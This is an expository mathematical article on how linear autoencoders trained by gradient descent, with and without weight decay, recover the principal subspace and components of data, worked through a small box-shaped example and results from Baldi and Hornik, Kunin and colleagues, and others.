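# Regularised linear autoencoders and principal components: when and how gradient training recovers the leading subspace

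## Linear autoencoders, principal components and three degrees of recovery

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The encoder turns each input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into a vector of the original size. Because the list is shorter than the input, the network cannot simply copy the input, and the list serves as a compressed description of the data. In a linear autoencoder, the encoder and decoder are each a single matrix. The encoder W1 is k × m and the decoder W2 is m × k, with k < m, so the output for an input x with m entries is W2W1x. The k entries of W1x are the latent units.

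Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method, solves the same problem directly, using standard linear algebra to find the best linear compression of a dataset. Plaut (2018) concedes in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that an autoencoder is a highly inefficient way to compute PCA on small datasets. The linear autoencoder is of interest mostly as a way to study how networks learn representations. Engineers reuse the internal representations of large networks for new tasks, but *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) points out that one can learn little about those representations from training and validation accuracy. In some theoretical settings a network can fit its targets without forming any meaningful representation. For most networks nobody knows what the right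 representation would be, but PCA supplies it exactly for the linear autoencoder, so one can check which parts of it gradient training finds, and how fast.

### Variance and principal directions

The data are n points, each a vector of m numbers, with their mean subtracted so that they are centred at the origin. The points form the columns of a matrix X. Their covariance matrix is (1/n)XXᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance of the data along any vector u of length one is uᵀ(1/n)XXᵀu.

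PCA first finds the direction of largest variance. It then removes each point's component along that direction, finds the direction of largest variance in what is left, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions it stretches without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance along the direction. The principal directions u_1, u_2, … are these eigenvectors in descending order of their variances σ_1², σ_2², …, and they are at right angles to one another. The first k span the leading subspace.

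A small running example consists of eight points in three dimensions, at the corners (±2, ±1, ±0.5) of a box. Their mean is zero, their variances along the three axes are 4, 1 and 0.25, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The principal directions are therefore the axes, u_1 = (1, 0, 0), u_2 = (0, 1, 0) and u_3 = (0, 0, 1). With k = 2, the leading subspace is the plane of the first two axes. Real data would lie at an angle to the axes, but rotating the box would only rotate the principal directions and the leading subspace with it.

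Software often finds the principal directions by a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the data, without forming the covariance matrix. Any matrix X factors as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values. The columns of U are the left singular vectors, and the columns of V are the right singular vectors. Within each set, the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. For centred data, the left singular vectors are the principal directions, and the square of the i-th singular value, divided by n, is σ_i². The SVD also applies to a decoder. A decoder with two latent units maps the circle of latent vectors of length one to an ellipse in the data space. The left singular vectors point along the axes of this ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the axes.

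### The best possible reconstruction

Training adjusts W1 and W2 to make the average squared reconstruction error small. This average is the loss,

L(W1, W2) = (1/n)‖X − W2W1X‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squares of all entries of a matrix.

Most networks also add constants called biases, b1 to the encoder's output and b2 to the decoder's. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that biases are unnecessary when the data are centred. The two biases affect the output only through b = W2b1 + b2. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to b to zero gives b = x̄ − W2W1x̄, where x̄ is the mean of the data, and substituting this back leaves exactly the loss of a bias-free autoencoder on the centred points. Lifting the box by 7 along its third axis makes the best bias (0, 0, 7) and leaves the best weights unchanged.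 Without either biases or centring, the autoencoder would use one of its two latent units to represent the offset, because the mean square of the third coordinate, measured from the origin, is now 49.25.

The autoencoder passes each point through k numbers, so the reconstructed points W2W1X lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and the matrix W2W1X has rank at most k. This limits how small the loss can become. *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) gives the best approximation under this constraint. Its procedure amounts to taking the SVD of X, keeping the k largest singular values, setting the rest to zero and multiplying the factors together again. No other matrix of rank at most k comes closer to X in the sum of squared differences, and the remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

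For centred data, this truncated matrix is the orthogonal projection of every point onto the leading subspace. An autoencoder performs this projection exactly when the columns of W2 are u_1, …, u_k and W1 = W2ᵀ, so no linear map through k latent units reconstructs the data better than projection onto the leading subspace. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, stated this result for networks and wrote the lowest loss as the total variance minus the k variances that the projection keeps. In the box example, the total variance is 5.25 and the projection keeps 4 + 1, so the best reconstruction has an error of 0.25. Each corner (±2, ±1, ±0.5) is reconstructed as (±2, ±1, 0). Keeping the first and third directions instead would leave an error of 1.

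The theorem determines the product W2W1 but not the two factors, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged.

### Gradient descent, weight decay and the scale of λ

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. It stops only at a critical point, a setting of the weights where the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) is zero. A critical point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

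Kunin and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest possible autoencoder, in which the encoder and decoder are single numbers, w1 and w2. For one-dimensional data of variance 4, the loss is 4(1 − w2w1)². At w1 = w2 = 0, both partial derivatives are zero and the loss is 4. The loss falls to 2.25 at w1 = w2 = 0.5 but rises to 6.25 at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = −0.5, so the origin is a saddle. Gradient descent that starts exactly at the origin stays there. The minima are all the pairs with w2w1 = 1.

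Practitioners commonly add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Here the penalty is λ(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²), where λ > 0 sets its strength. Its gradient with respect to each weight is 2λ times that weight, so every step of gradient descent also shrinks all weights by the same small fraction, hence the name.

The effect of a given λ depends on how a paper scales its loss. Bao and colleagues average the reconstruction error over the n data points, so σ_i² is an eigenvalue of (1/n)XXᵀ. What follows uses the same convention. Kunin and colleagues sum the error instead and take their eigenvalues from XXᵀ. Multiplying the averaged loss and its penalty by n converts the first convention to the second. The minimising weights stay the same, while λ becomes nλ and σ_i² becomes nσ_i². The effect of weight decay depends on the ratio λ/σ_i², which does not change. For the eight corners of the box, a penalty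 of λ = 0.5 on the averaged scale becomes 4 on the summed scale, the leading eigenvalue goes from 4 to 32, and the ratio stays at 0.125. One experiment by Kunin and colleagues uses 20 points in 20 dimensions with singular values 1, 2, …, 20 and λ = 10. On the averaged scale that is λ = 0.5, with variances between 0.05 and 20.

### What it means to recover the components

PCA finds a subspace, a set of directions within it and an order among those directions. A trained autoencoder may recover all three or only some of them, and the claim that autoencoders "learn PCA" is often made without specifying which.

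*Subspace recovery* means that the columns of the decoder span the leading subspace but may be any basis of it. *Recovery up to rotation* means that an SVD of the decoder yields the principal directions, although individual latent units still mix them. *Ordered recovery* means that latent unit i represents principal direction i, up to sign. The table gives a decoder of each kind for the box, along with its loss, the correlation between its two latent units, and its loss after deleting the second unit without retraining.

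| Degree of recovery | Columns of the decoder | Loss | Correlation of the latent units | Loss without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.95 | 16.25 |
| Up to rotation | (0.66, 0.50, 0) and (0.66, −0.50, 0) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 2.63 |
| Ordered | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The decoder with columns (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) is paired with an encoder whose latent units are x_1 − x_2 and 2x_2 − x_1. For the corner (2, 1, 0.5) these are 1 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 1, 0), the best possible reconstruction. One cannot tell from the loss that each unit mixes the first two coordinates. An SVD of the decoder does not separate the coordinates either, because its left singular vectors, (0.85, 0.53, 0) and (−0.53, 0.85, 0), are about 32 degrees from the principal directions.

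With the columns (0.66, 0.50, 0) and (0.66, −0.50, 0), and W1 = W2ᵀ, each latent unit again mixes both directions, and the two units have the same variance. But the decoder maps the unit circle of latent vectors to an ellipse with its longer axis along u_1, with half-length 0.94, and its shorter axis along u_2, with half-length 0.71. Rotating the latent units does not change this ellipse, so the SVD of the decoder returns the principal directions whatever the rotation. These weights are a minimum of the loss with weight decay at λ = 0.5, which shrinks the reconstruction and raises the error from 0.25 to 0.56. The SVD can identify the directions only because the axes are unequal. Perpendicular columns of equal length, such as (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), give a circle, which has no preferred axes, so the decoder determines only the subspace.

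These two cases are easy to confuse in practice. Plaut trained a linear autoencoder with 16 latent units on MNIST, which contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The columns of the decoder looked nothing like the principal directions of the images, but its left singular vectors matched them closely, apart from a reversed sign in seven of the sixteen. In an early version of the paper, Plaut claimed to prove that this match holds for every decoder with minimal reconstruction error. The proof was wrong, and a later version keeps the claim as a hypothesis. The decoder with columns (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) is a counterexample. Kunin and colleagues read the code and found that Plaut had trained with weight decay, which probably explains the match.

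Ordered recovery needs no SVD. In the example, the first latent unit holds the first coordinate and the second unit holds the second, and their correlation is zero. The last column of the table shows a practical advantage that Plaut describes as nesting, which means that the first few components for a large k are also the best solution for a smaller k. Deleting the second unit of the ordered autoencoder leaves an error of 1.25, the lowest that any autoencoder with a single unit can reach. The same deletion from the autoencoder that recovers only the subspace leaves an error of 16.25, about three times the 5.25 that results from returning zero for every input. A low reconstruction error is therefore not enough for anyone who wants to interpret single latent units or shorten the code after training.

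PCA does not define individual principal directions when their variances are equal. Suppose the variances of the box were 4, 4 and 0.25. Along a direction at angle θ in the plane of the first two axes, the variance would be 4cos²θ + 4sin²θ, which is 4 for every θ. Every direction in the plane would then be an eigenvector, and any perpendicular pair could serve as the principal directions, so there would be no single first component for an autoencoder to find. The leading subspace, which is the plane itself, would still be unique. Bao and colleagues and Kunin and colleagues both assume distinct variances for this reason. Baldi and Hornik consider such an assumption harmless because noise and rounding break exact ties in real data, but when two variances are nearly equal, a slight change in the data can still rotate their directions a long way. If the tie is between the last component kept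 and the first one dropped, as with variances of 4, 1 and 1 and k = 2, the subspace is no longer unique either, because every plane that contains u_1 leaves the same error of 1. This is the one exception that Eckart and Young attach to the uniqueness of their solution.

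## Why training without a penalty finds the subspace but not the components

Let U_k be the m × k matrix whose columns are the first k principal directions, so that the decoder U_k and the encoder U_kᵀ perform the optimal projection. Replacing any encoder W1 by GW1 and its decoder W2 by W2G⁻¹, where G is an invertible k × k matrix, leaves every output unchanged:

(W2G⁻¹)(GW1)x = W2W1x,

so the loss stays the same too.

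Applying this to the projection gives a minimum (GU_kᵀ, U_kG⁻¹) for every invertible G. When all variances are positive and the leading subspace is unique, these are the only minima, because W2W1 must equal U_kU_kᵀ. The columns of W2 then span the leading subspace, so W2 = U_kG⁻¹ for some invertible G, and therefore W1 = GU_kᵀ. The minima form a continuous surface with k² dimensions, one for each entry of G. For the box with k = 2, the surface has four dimensions and lies in the twelve-dimensional space of weights. The decoder with columns (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) corresponds to the point on this surface where G has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

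Every basis of the leading subspace gives the same minimum loss. Away from the minima, every setting of the weights also belongs to a family of settings with equal loss, and the gradient is perpendicular to that family. Gradient descent therefore never pushes the weights towards a particular basis, and the final basis depends on the starting weights.

Bourlard and Kamp described these minima in 1988. In *Autoencoders reloaded*, Bourlard and Kabil (2022) restate the result that the best decoder is U_k times the inverse of an arbitrary invertible matrix. They add that the best encoder is the transpose of the decoder, but this holds only if the arbitrary matrix is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). For example, the best encoder for the decoder with columns (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) is not its transpose. In 1989, Baldi and Hornik predicted that G would look rather "random" at the end of a typical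 run. They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA and had seemed to spread the work evenly over the hidden units.

Experiments are consistent with this. Kunin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten latent units on their 20 points in 20 dimensions for 4,000 passes through the data. Without a penalty, the singular vectors of the trained map W2W1 did not match the principal directions. A match was not expected, because a projection has k singular values equal to one and an SVD may return any orthonormal basis of its range. On 10,000 MNIST images with nine latent units, the decoder's left singular vectors matched the principal directions only in the run with weight decay, which removes most of the symmetry.

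### Where the gradient is zero

The symmetry explains why training does not recover the components, but not why it finds the leading subspace, since gradient descent could in principle settle in a poor local minimum. Bourlard and Kamp had described only the minima. Baldi and Hornik classified all the critical points and showed that there are no poor local minima.

Write S for the covariance matrix (1/n)XXᵀ. At a critical point, the derivatives of the loss with respect to both matrices vanish:

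W2ᵀ(I − W2W1)S = 0 (encoder),

(I − W2W1)SW1ᵀ = 0 (decoder).

Suppose W2 has full rank k and all variances are positive, so S has an inverse. Cancelling S in the encoder equation gives W1 = (W2ᵀW2)⁻¹W2ᵀ. This is the ordinary least-squares solution. For a fixed decoder, the loss is a convex quadratic function of the encoder with a single minimum. W2W1 is then P, the orthogonal projection onto the column space of W2.

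The decoder equation limits which projections are possible. Multiplying it on the right by W2ᵀ gives (I − P)SP = 0, or SP = PSP. Since PSP is symmetric, SP is too, so SP = PS. In coordinates along the principal directions, S is diagonal with entries σ_1², σ_2², …, and the entry of SP − PS in row i and column j is (σ_i² − σ_j²)p_ij. This entry must be zero, so if the variances are distinct, p_ij is zero whenever i and j differ. A diagonal projection has only ones and zeros on its diagonal, and since P has rank k, it has exactly k ones.

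A critical point of rank k is therefore specified by a choice of k principal directions and an arbitrary G. Its loss is the total variance minus the variances of the chosen directions. For the box, the loss is 0.25 for directions 1 and 2, 1 for directions 1 and 3, and 4 for directions 2 and 3.

Only the leading choice is a minimum. Any other choice includes some direction u_j and omits some u_i of larger variance. Baldi and Hornik tilt u_j slightly towards u_i, replacing it by (u_j + εu_i)/√(1 + ε²), and adjust the encoder to match. The loss falls by

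ε²(σ_i² − σ_j²)/(1 + ε²),

which is positive however small ε is. For the box, tilting u_3 towards u_2 with ε = 0.1 lowers the loss of the plane {1, 3} from 1 to 0.993. Such a point cannot be a maximum either, because with the decoder held fixed any change of the encoder raises the loss. It is a saddle.

Distinct variances force P to be diagonal. If two variances are equal, the entry p_ij that links them is free, and the isolated choices become continuous families. Positive variances allow S to be cancelled. This premise fails more often than Baldi and Hornik suggest, since centred data with no more points than dimensions always have zero variance in some direction. The encoder weights along such a direction do not affect the loss, so training leaves them at their random starting values. This does not harm the reconstruction of the training data, but it may badly distort the reconstruction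 of a new point that extends in that direction.

### The loss as a function of a plane

When the encoder is optimal for its decoder, the loss is the mean squared distance of the data points from the k-dimensional plane that the decoder spans, so it depends only on that plane. Kunin and colleagues study this loss on the Grassmannian, the space of all k-dimensional planes through the origin, which has k(m − k) dimensions. The symmetry disappears there because all bases of a plane correspond to the same point. If the variances along the principal directions are distinct, the loss has "m choose k" critical points, one for each set of k principal directions, and exactly one is a minimum.

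One can also count the ways down from each critical point. Near the plane with directions i_1 < … < i_k, the k(m − k) independent movements are rotations of one included direction towards one excluded direction. A rotation lowers the loss if the excluded direction has the larger variance. There are i_j − 1 directions with more variance than direction i_j, and j − 1 of them are already in the plane, which leaves i_j − j. The number of descending directions is therefore

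(i_1 − 1) + (i_2 − 2) + … + (i_k − k).

For the box this gives 0 for the plane {1, 2}, 1 for {1, 3} and 2 for {2, 3}. The whole landscape is easy to picture here, because a plane in three dimensions is determined by its normal, the vector of length one perpendicular to it. If the normal is (a, b, c), the mean squared distance of the corners from the plane is the variance along the normal,

4a² + b² + 0.25c².

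The loss is a function on the sphere of unit normals, where opposite points represent the same plane. It is lowest at ±u_3, the normals to the leading plane, has saddles at ±u_2, and is highest at ±u_1. At ±u_1, turning the normal towards either u_2 or u_3 lowers the loss, but at ±u_2 only turning it towards u_3 does. For Kunin and colleagues' 20-dimensional data with k = 10, there are 184,756 critical subspaces, and the one with the highest loss has 100 descending directions.

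### Critical points of lower rank

The loss also has critical points where W2W1 has rank below k. The simplest is the origin, where all weights are zero. In another, one latent unit of the box autoencoder carries u_1 and the other has zero weights. The output is then the input's projection onto u_1, and the loss is 1.25.

Baldi and Hornik show that these points are also saddles. While the decoder ignores a unit, changing the unit's encoder weights doesn't affect the output. Suppose those weights become δu_2 for a small δ. The decoder is then no longer optimal for the encoder, so some small change to the decoder must lower the loss. If the decoder adds εu_2 times the unit's value, the second coordinate of the output is δε times its true value, and the loss is 0.25 + (1 − δε)². With δ = ε = 0.1, the loss falls from 1.25 to 1.230. Because the improvement depends on the product of two small numbers,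 a unit with nearly zero weights is slow to start contributing.

A critical point of rank ℓ keeps ℓ principal directions. Kunin and colleagues count (k − ℓ)(m − ℓ) descending directions there, in addition to the rotations, because each of the k − ℓ idle units could begin to carry any of the m − ℓ unused directions.

| Principal directions kept | Loss | Descending directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
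| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| none | 5.25 | 6 |

Baldi notes in *Linear Learning* that saddles with a lower loss are harder to leave because they have fewer descending directions along which to escape. The table fits this tendency, but there are exceptions. With variances of 10, 5, 4.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and k = 2, keeping directions 1 and 5 gives a loss of 10.1 and three descending directions, while keeping 2 and 3 gives a higher loss, 10.3, but only two descending directions.

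*Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) extends this classification to complex weights. The minimum is again determined only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, and every other critical point is a saddle.

### From the landscape to a guarantee about training

Even without poor local minima, gradient descent might not reach a minimum, because it could stop at a saddle or the weights could grow without limit.

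Training from most starting points does not get stuck at a saddle if the saddle is strict, meaning that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The counts above show that every saddle of a linear autoencoder with distinct, positive variances is strict. A rank-k point that misses a leading direction has at least one improving rotation, and a lower-rank point has at least one idle unit. This result depends on the network having only two layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of a linear network of any depth is global, but that networks with more than two layers have saddles without downward curvature. For example, with three weights in a row and one-dimensional data of variance 4, the loss near the origin is roughly 4 − 8w1w2w3. All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, whereas the two-weight version, 4 −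 8w1w2, curves downwards along w1 = w2.

Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, supply the rest of the argument for gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss never rises along the flow, which keeps the product W2W1 bounded if the covariance matrix is invertible. The imbalance matrix W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 stays constant, which prevents one factor from growing without bound while the other shrinks. A theorem of Łojasiewicz then implies that the weights converge to a single critical point instead of continuing to move along a surface of them. The starting points from which the flow ends at a strict saddle form a set of zero volume, so from random starting weights the flow reaches a global minimum with probability one.

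Gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every start, but not from all of them, so Kunin and colleagues' claim that it will do so regardless of the initialisation is slightly too strong. In the autoencoder with a single weight on each side, every start on the line w2 = −w1 leads to the saddle at the origin. Bah and colleagues identify exactly which starts fail for an autoencoder whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder and whose decoder columns begin perpendicular and of length one. If σ_k² is larger than σ_{k+1}², the flow finds the leading subspace unless the starting plane contains a direction perpendicular to that subspace. For the box, the starting planes that fail are those that contain u_3, and any tilt that removes u_3 from the plane, however small, is enough for the flow to succeed.

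Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, a case that Bah and colleagues leave to later work. They quote a version of the saddle result for step-by-step methods, but it requires the map from one setting of the weights to the next to be locally invertible everywhere. The curvature of this loss grows without bound as the weights grow, so no fixed step size meets the requirement for all weights. In the one-dimensional example with variance 4, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 converges from w1 = w2 = 0.5 to the minimum at w1 = w2 = 1. From w1 = w2 = 3, the first step overshoots to −16.2 and the run diverges. The guarantee for gradient descent therefore holds only if the weights stay in a bounded region and the steps are small enough for that region.

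The theorem also sets no useful time limit, since even a run that took a billion steps would satisfy it. Near the origin, with w1 = w2, each step of size 0.01 multiplies the weights by about 1.08 if the variance is 4, so they take about 150 steps to grow from a millionth to a tenth. If the variance is 0.04, the factor is 1.0008 and the same growth takes about 14,400 steps.

During such a delay the loss barely changes, so an observer may think training has finished. On the 20-dimensional data of Kunin and colleagues, the lowest saddle has a single descending direction and a loss of 20.3, only about 5% above the minimum of 19.25. Bourlard and Kabil recall a 1988 experiment with 60 speech vectors of 16 entries each and a network with five hidden units, in which every run from random weights got stuck at a higher error than the SVD solution. They blame local minima. The hidden units were nonlinear,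 so the theorem does not rule this out, but slow progress past a saddle would have looked much the same. Baldi and Hornik expected saddles to cause little trouble in practice, partly because networks usually learn from one or a few examples at a time, and the resulting noise moves the weights off the exact gradient path.

### Equal variances at the cut-off

Subspace recovery is hardest when σ_k² = σ_{k+1}². With variances of 4, 1 and 1, for example, every plane that contains u_1 is optimal. A plane with unit normal (a, b, c) has loss 4a² + b² + c² = 1 + 3a², so the optimal planes are those whose normals lie on the circle a = 0. They include the plane {1, 3}, which was previously a saddle.

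There is still no poor local minimum, and Bah and colleagues prove convergence to a global minimum from almost every start without assuming distinct variances. Training therefore brings the loss to its lowest value, but the plane it finds depends on the start. With the transposed encoder and perpendicular decoder columns of length one, the flow removes the first component of the normal and leaves the ratio of b to c unchanged, so two runs from different random starts will generally end with different planes, however long they train.

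Noise breaks exact ties between variances but leaves near-ties. With variances of 4, 1.01 and 1, the leading plane is again unique. If a plane contains u_1 but its normal is tilted by an angle θ from u_3 towards u_2, its loss is 1 + 0.01 sin²θ, so a plane tilted by 45 degrees has a loss only 0.005 above the minimum. Under the same flow, tan θ shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the eigengap, σ_2² − σ_3². That gap is 0.01 here and 0.75 in the original box, so the last rotation takes about 75 times as long. A run that stops when the loss seems to have settled may have almost the minimum loss and still be far from the leading subspace.

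## What weight decay changes

An autoencoder with one weight on each side already shows most of what weight decay does. For one-dimensional data of variance σ², the loss with the penalty is

σ²(1 − w2w1)² + λ(w1² + w2²).

Both partial derivatives vanish when

λw1 = σ²w2(1 − w2w1) and λw2 = σ²w1(1 − w2w1).

Multiplying the left equation by w1 and the right one by w2 makes their right-hand sides equal, so w1² = w2². The weights cannot have opposite signs, because with w2 = −w1 the left equation becomes λw1 = −σ²w1(1 + w1²), which holds only at zero. They are therefore equal, and if they are not zero,

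w1w2 = 1 − λ/σ².

For a variance of 4 and λ = 0.5, the product w1w2 is 0.875, so the minima are w1 = w2 = 0.94 and w1 = w2 = −0.94. Without the penalty, every pair with product one is a minimum, including w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1. The penalty adds about 50 to the loss at that pair but only 1 at w1 = w2 = 1.

If λ > σ², the equation for the product has no real solution with equal weights, so the origin is the only critical point. Near the origin, with w1 = w2 = w, the loss is about σ² + 2(λ − σ²)w². The origin is therefore a saddle when λ < σ² and the global minimum when λ > σ². When it is the global minimum, the trained autoencoder returns zero for every input. Kunin and colleagues conjectured their general theorems after working out this case, and the matrix results closely resemble it.

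### Why only rotations and reflections survive

Replacing W1 by GW1 and W2 by W2G⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged for any invertible G, but it usually changes the size of the weights. G is a symmetry of the penalised loss only if ‖GW1‖² + ‖W2G⁻¹‖² equals ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² for all weights. Setting W2 = 0 shows that G must preserve the length of every vector, so it must be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). Conversely, every orthogonal G preserves both terms. With a single latent unit, the only such change is to reverse the sign of both weight vectors.

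The minima of the unpenalised loss show how strongly the penalty separates the other choices of G. They have the form (GU_kᵀ, U_kG⁻¹), and if g_1, …, g_k are the singular values of G, their penalty is

λ Σ (g_i² + 1/g_i²).

Each term is at least 2, and equals 2 only if g_i = 1, so the penalty is smallest exactly when G is orthogonal. For the box, the squared entries of the decoder with columns (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) add up to 7, and so do those of its encoder. At λ = 0.2 their penalty is 2.8, compared with 0.8 for any perpendicular pair of unit columns in the same plane.

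Weight decay reduces the dimension of the surface of minima from k² to k(k − 1)/2, provided all k leading variances exceed λ. For k = 2, the dimension falls from four to one, and the remaining dimension corresponds to the angle of rotation between the two latent units. For k = 10, it falls from 100 to 45.

### The Transpose Theorem

In the scalar case the two weights are equal at every critical point. The Transpose Theorem of Kunin and colleagues generalises this to W1 = W2ᵀ, and it covers saddles as well as minima. Let S be the covariance matrix, M = W2W1 the whole map, and R = (I − M)S. Setting the derivatives of the penalised loss to zero gives

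W2ᵀR = λW1 (encoder),

RW1ᵀ = λW2 (decoder).

The proof begins by showing that R is symmetric. Multiplying the decoder equation on the right by W2ᵀ gives

SMᵀ − MSMᵀ = λW2W2ᵀ.

The matrices MSMᵀ and W2W2ᵀ are symmetric, so SMᵀ is symmetric too, which means SMᵀ = MS. Therefore R = S − MS is symmetric.

The next step is to show that R has no negative eigenvalues. Expanding (I − M)S(I − M)ᵀ and substituting the previous equation yields

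R = (I − M)S(I − M)ᵀ + λW2W2ᵀ.

The first term is the covariance matrix of the reconstruction errors. Variance in any direction is at least zero, so this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The second term is a matrix times its own transpose, so it has none either, and neither does their sum.

Since R is symmetric, transposing the decoder equation gives W1R = λW2ᵀ. Subtracting the encoder equation from this and collecting terms leaves

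(W1 − W2ᵀ)(R + λI) = 0.

All eigenvalues of R + λI are at least λ > 0, so the matrix is invertible, and cancelling it gives W1 = W2ᵀ.

The proof does not require the variances to be distinct or positive, so it also covers a direction u with zero variance, where Su = 0. Training without a penalty leaves the encoder weights along u at their random starting values. With weight decay, applying the encoder equation to u gives λW1u = 0, so these weights are zero at every critical point.

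The theorem depends on the target being the input itself. For linear networks with other targets, weight decay has a weaker effect, called balance, which Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) describe in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*. If all layers have the same penalty, then W1W1ᵀ = W2ᵀW2 at every critical point, and the same relation holds between any two neighbouring layers of a deeper network. Balanced layers have the same singular values and share singular vectors in the hidden space between them, but the encoder's input directions may differ from the decoder's output directions, whereas in an autoencoder they coincide.

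### The Landscape Theorem

The Transpose Theorem makes it easy to find all the critical points when the variances are distinct. Since M = W2W2ᵀ is now symmetric, SMᵀ = MS becomes SM = MS. As in the case without a penalty, a matrix that commutes with S is diagonal in the coordinates of the principal directions. Let p_i be the diagonal entry of M for direction u_i, so that the autoencoder multiplies the component of its input along u_i by p_i. With W1 = W2ᵀ, multiplying the decoder equation on the right by W2ᵀ gives (I − M)SM = λM, or, entry by entry,

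(1 − p_i)σ_i²p_i = λp_i.

At a critical point, each p_i is either 0 or 1 − λ/σ_i². Because M is a matrix times its own transpose, p_i cannot be negative, so a critical point can keep only directions with variance above λ. It can keep at most k of them, because M has rank at most k.

Suppose that the autoencoder keeps all k leading directions. Let U be the matrix whose columns are these directions and D the diagonal matrix of their variances. The decoder is then

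W2 = U(I − λD⁻¹)^{1/2}Oᵀ,

where O is any k × k rotation or reflection, and the encoder is the transpose of W2. This is the central case of the Landscape Theorem of Kunin and colleagues. A critical point that keeps some other set of ℓ directions has the same form, with those directions and variances in U and D and a k × ℓ matrix O whose columns are perpendicular and of length one.

The formula is itself an SVD of the decoder, because U has orthonormal columns, the diagonal matrix has positive entries, and O is orthogonal. The left singular vectors of the decoder are therefore the principal directions, and the singular values, √(1 − λ/σ_i²), decrease in the same order as the variances. Since the variances are distinct, the singular values are too. The SVD is therefore unique up to signs, so it identifies the principal directions even though the decoder itself recovers them only up to the rotation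 O.

The loss at each critical point shows which directions the minimum keeps. A dropped direction contributes its full variance σ_i². A kept direction contributes σ_i²(1 − p_i)² for the reconstruction and 2λp_i for the penalty, which together make 2λ − λ²/σ_i². Keeping it therefore reduces the loss by

(σ_i² − λ)²/σ_i².

Above the threshold this saving increases with the variance, so the minimum keeps the leading k directions, or all those with variance above λ if there are fewer than k. For the box with λ = 0.2, the shrinkage factors are 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95 and 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8, and the corner (2, 1, 0.5) becomes (1.9, 0.8, 0). The three directions contribute 0.39, 0.36 and 0.25 to the loss, so its minimum is 1.00.

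| λ | Factor along u_1 | Factor along u_2 | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.88 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 |

At λ = 1.5 the second variance is below the threshold, so the decoder has rank one even though the autoencoder has two latent units. The decoder's SVD still returns u_1 but contains no information about u_2. Recovering k components therefore requires λ < σ_k².

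Kunin and colleagues remark that all information about directions below the threshold is lost, however many data points there are. This is correct if the loss is averaged over the data points and λ is fixed. But their paper sums the loss, so each eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of points, and with enough data any direction of positive variance exceeds a fixed λ. They also point out that probabilistic PCA has a similar threshold, with the noise variance in place of λ.

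### The penalty as a nuclear norm

Weight decay can remove whole directions, even though a penalty on squared weights normally makes them small but not exactly zero. This happens because of how the penalty affects the product W2W1. For two single weights, w1² + w2² is at least 2|w1w2|, with equality when the weights have the same size. With optimal weights, the penalty is therefore proportional to the absolute value of the product, not its square.

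For matrices, the nuclear norm ‖M‖_*, which is the sum of the singular values of M, takes the place of the absolute value. Let M = PΣQᵀ be an SVD that leaves out the zero singular values. The factors W2 = PΣ^{1/2} and W1 = Σ^{1/2}Qᵀ produce M, and the sum of their squared entries is 2‖M‖_*. No other factors with the same product can do better, because

‖M‖_* = tr(PᵀW2W1Q) ≤ ‖PᵀW2‖ ‖W1Q‖ ≤ ‖W2‖ ‖W1‖ ≤ ½(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²),

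where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because multiplying by P or Q in this way cannot increase the norm. Training an autoencoder with weight decay therefore has the same minimum as minimising

(1/n)‖X − MX‖² + 2λ‖M‖_*

over all maps M of rank at most k.

Along a single principal direction this objective is σ_i²(1 − p_i)² + 2λp_i for p_i ≥ 0. Its slope at p_i = 0 is 2(λ − σ_i²). If the variance is at most λ, the slope is not negative, so the best factor is exactly zero. Otherwise the minimum is at p_i = 1 − λ/σ_i². Together these cases give a soft threshold:

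p_i = max(0, 1 − λ/σ_i²).

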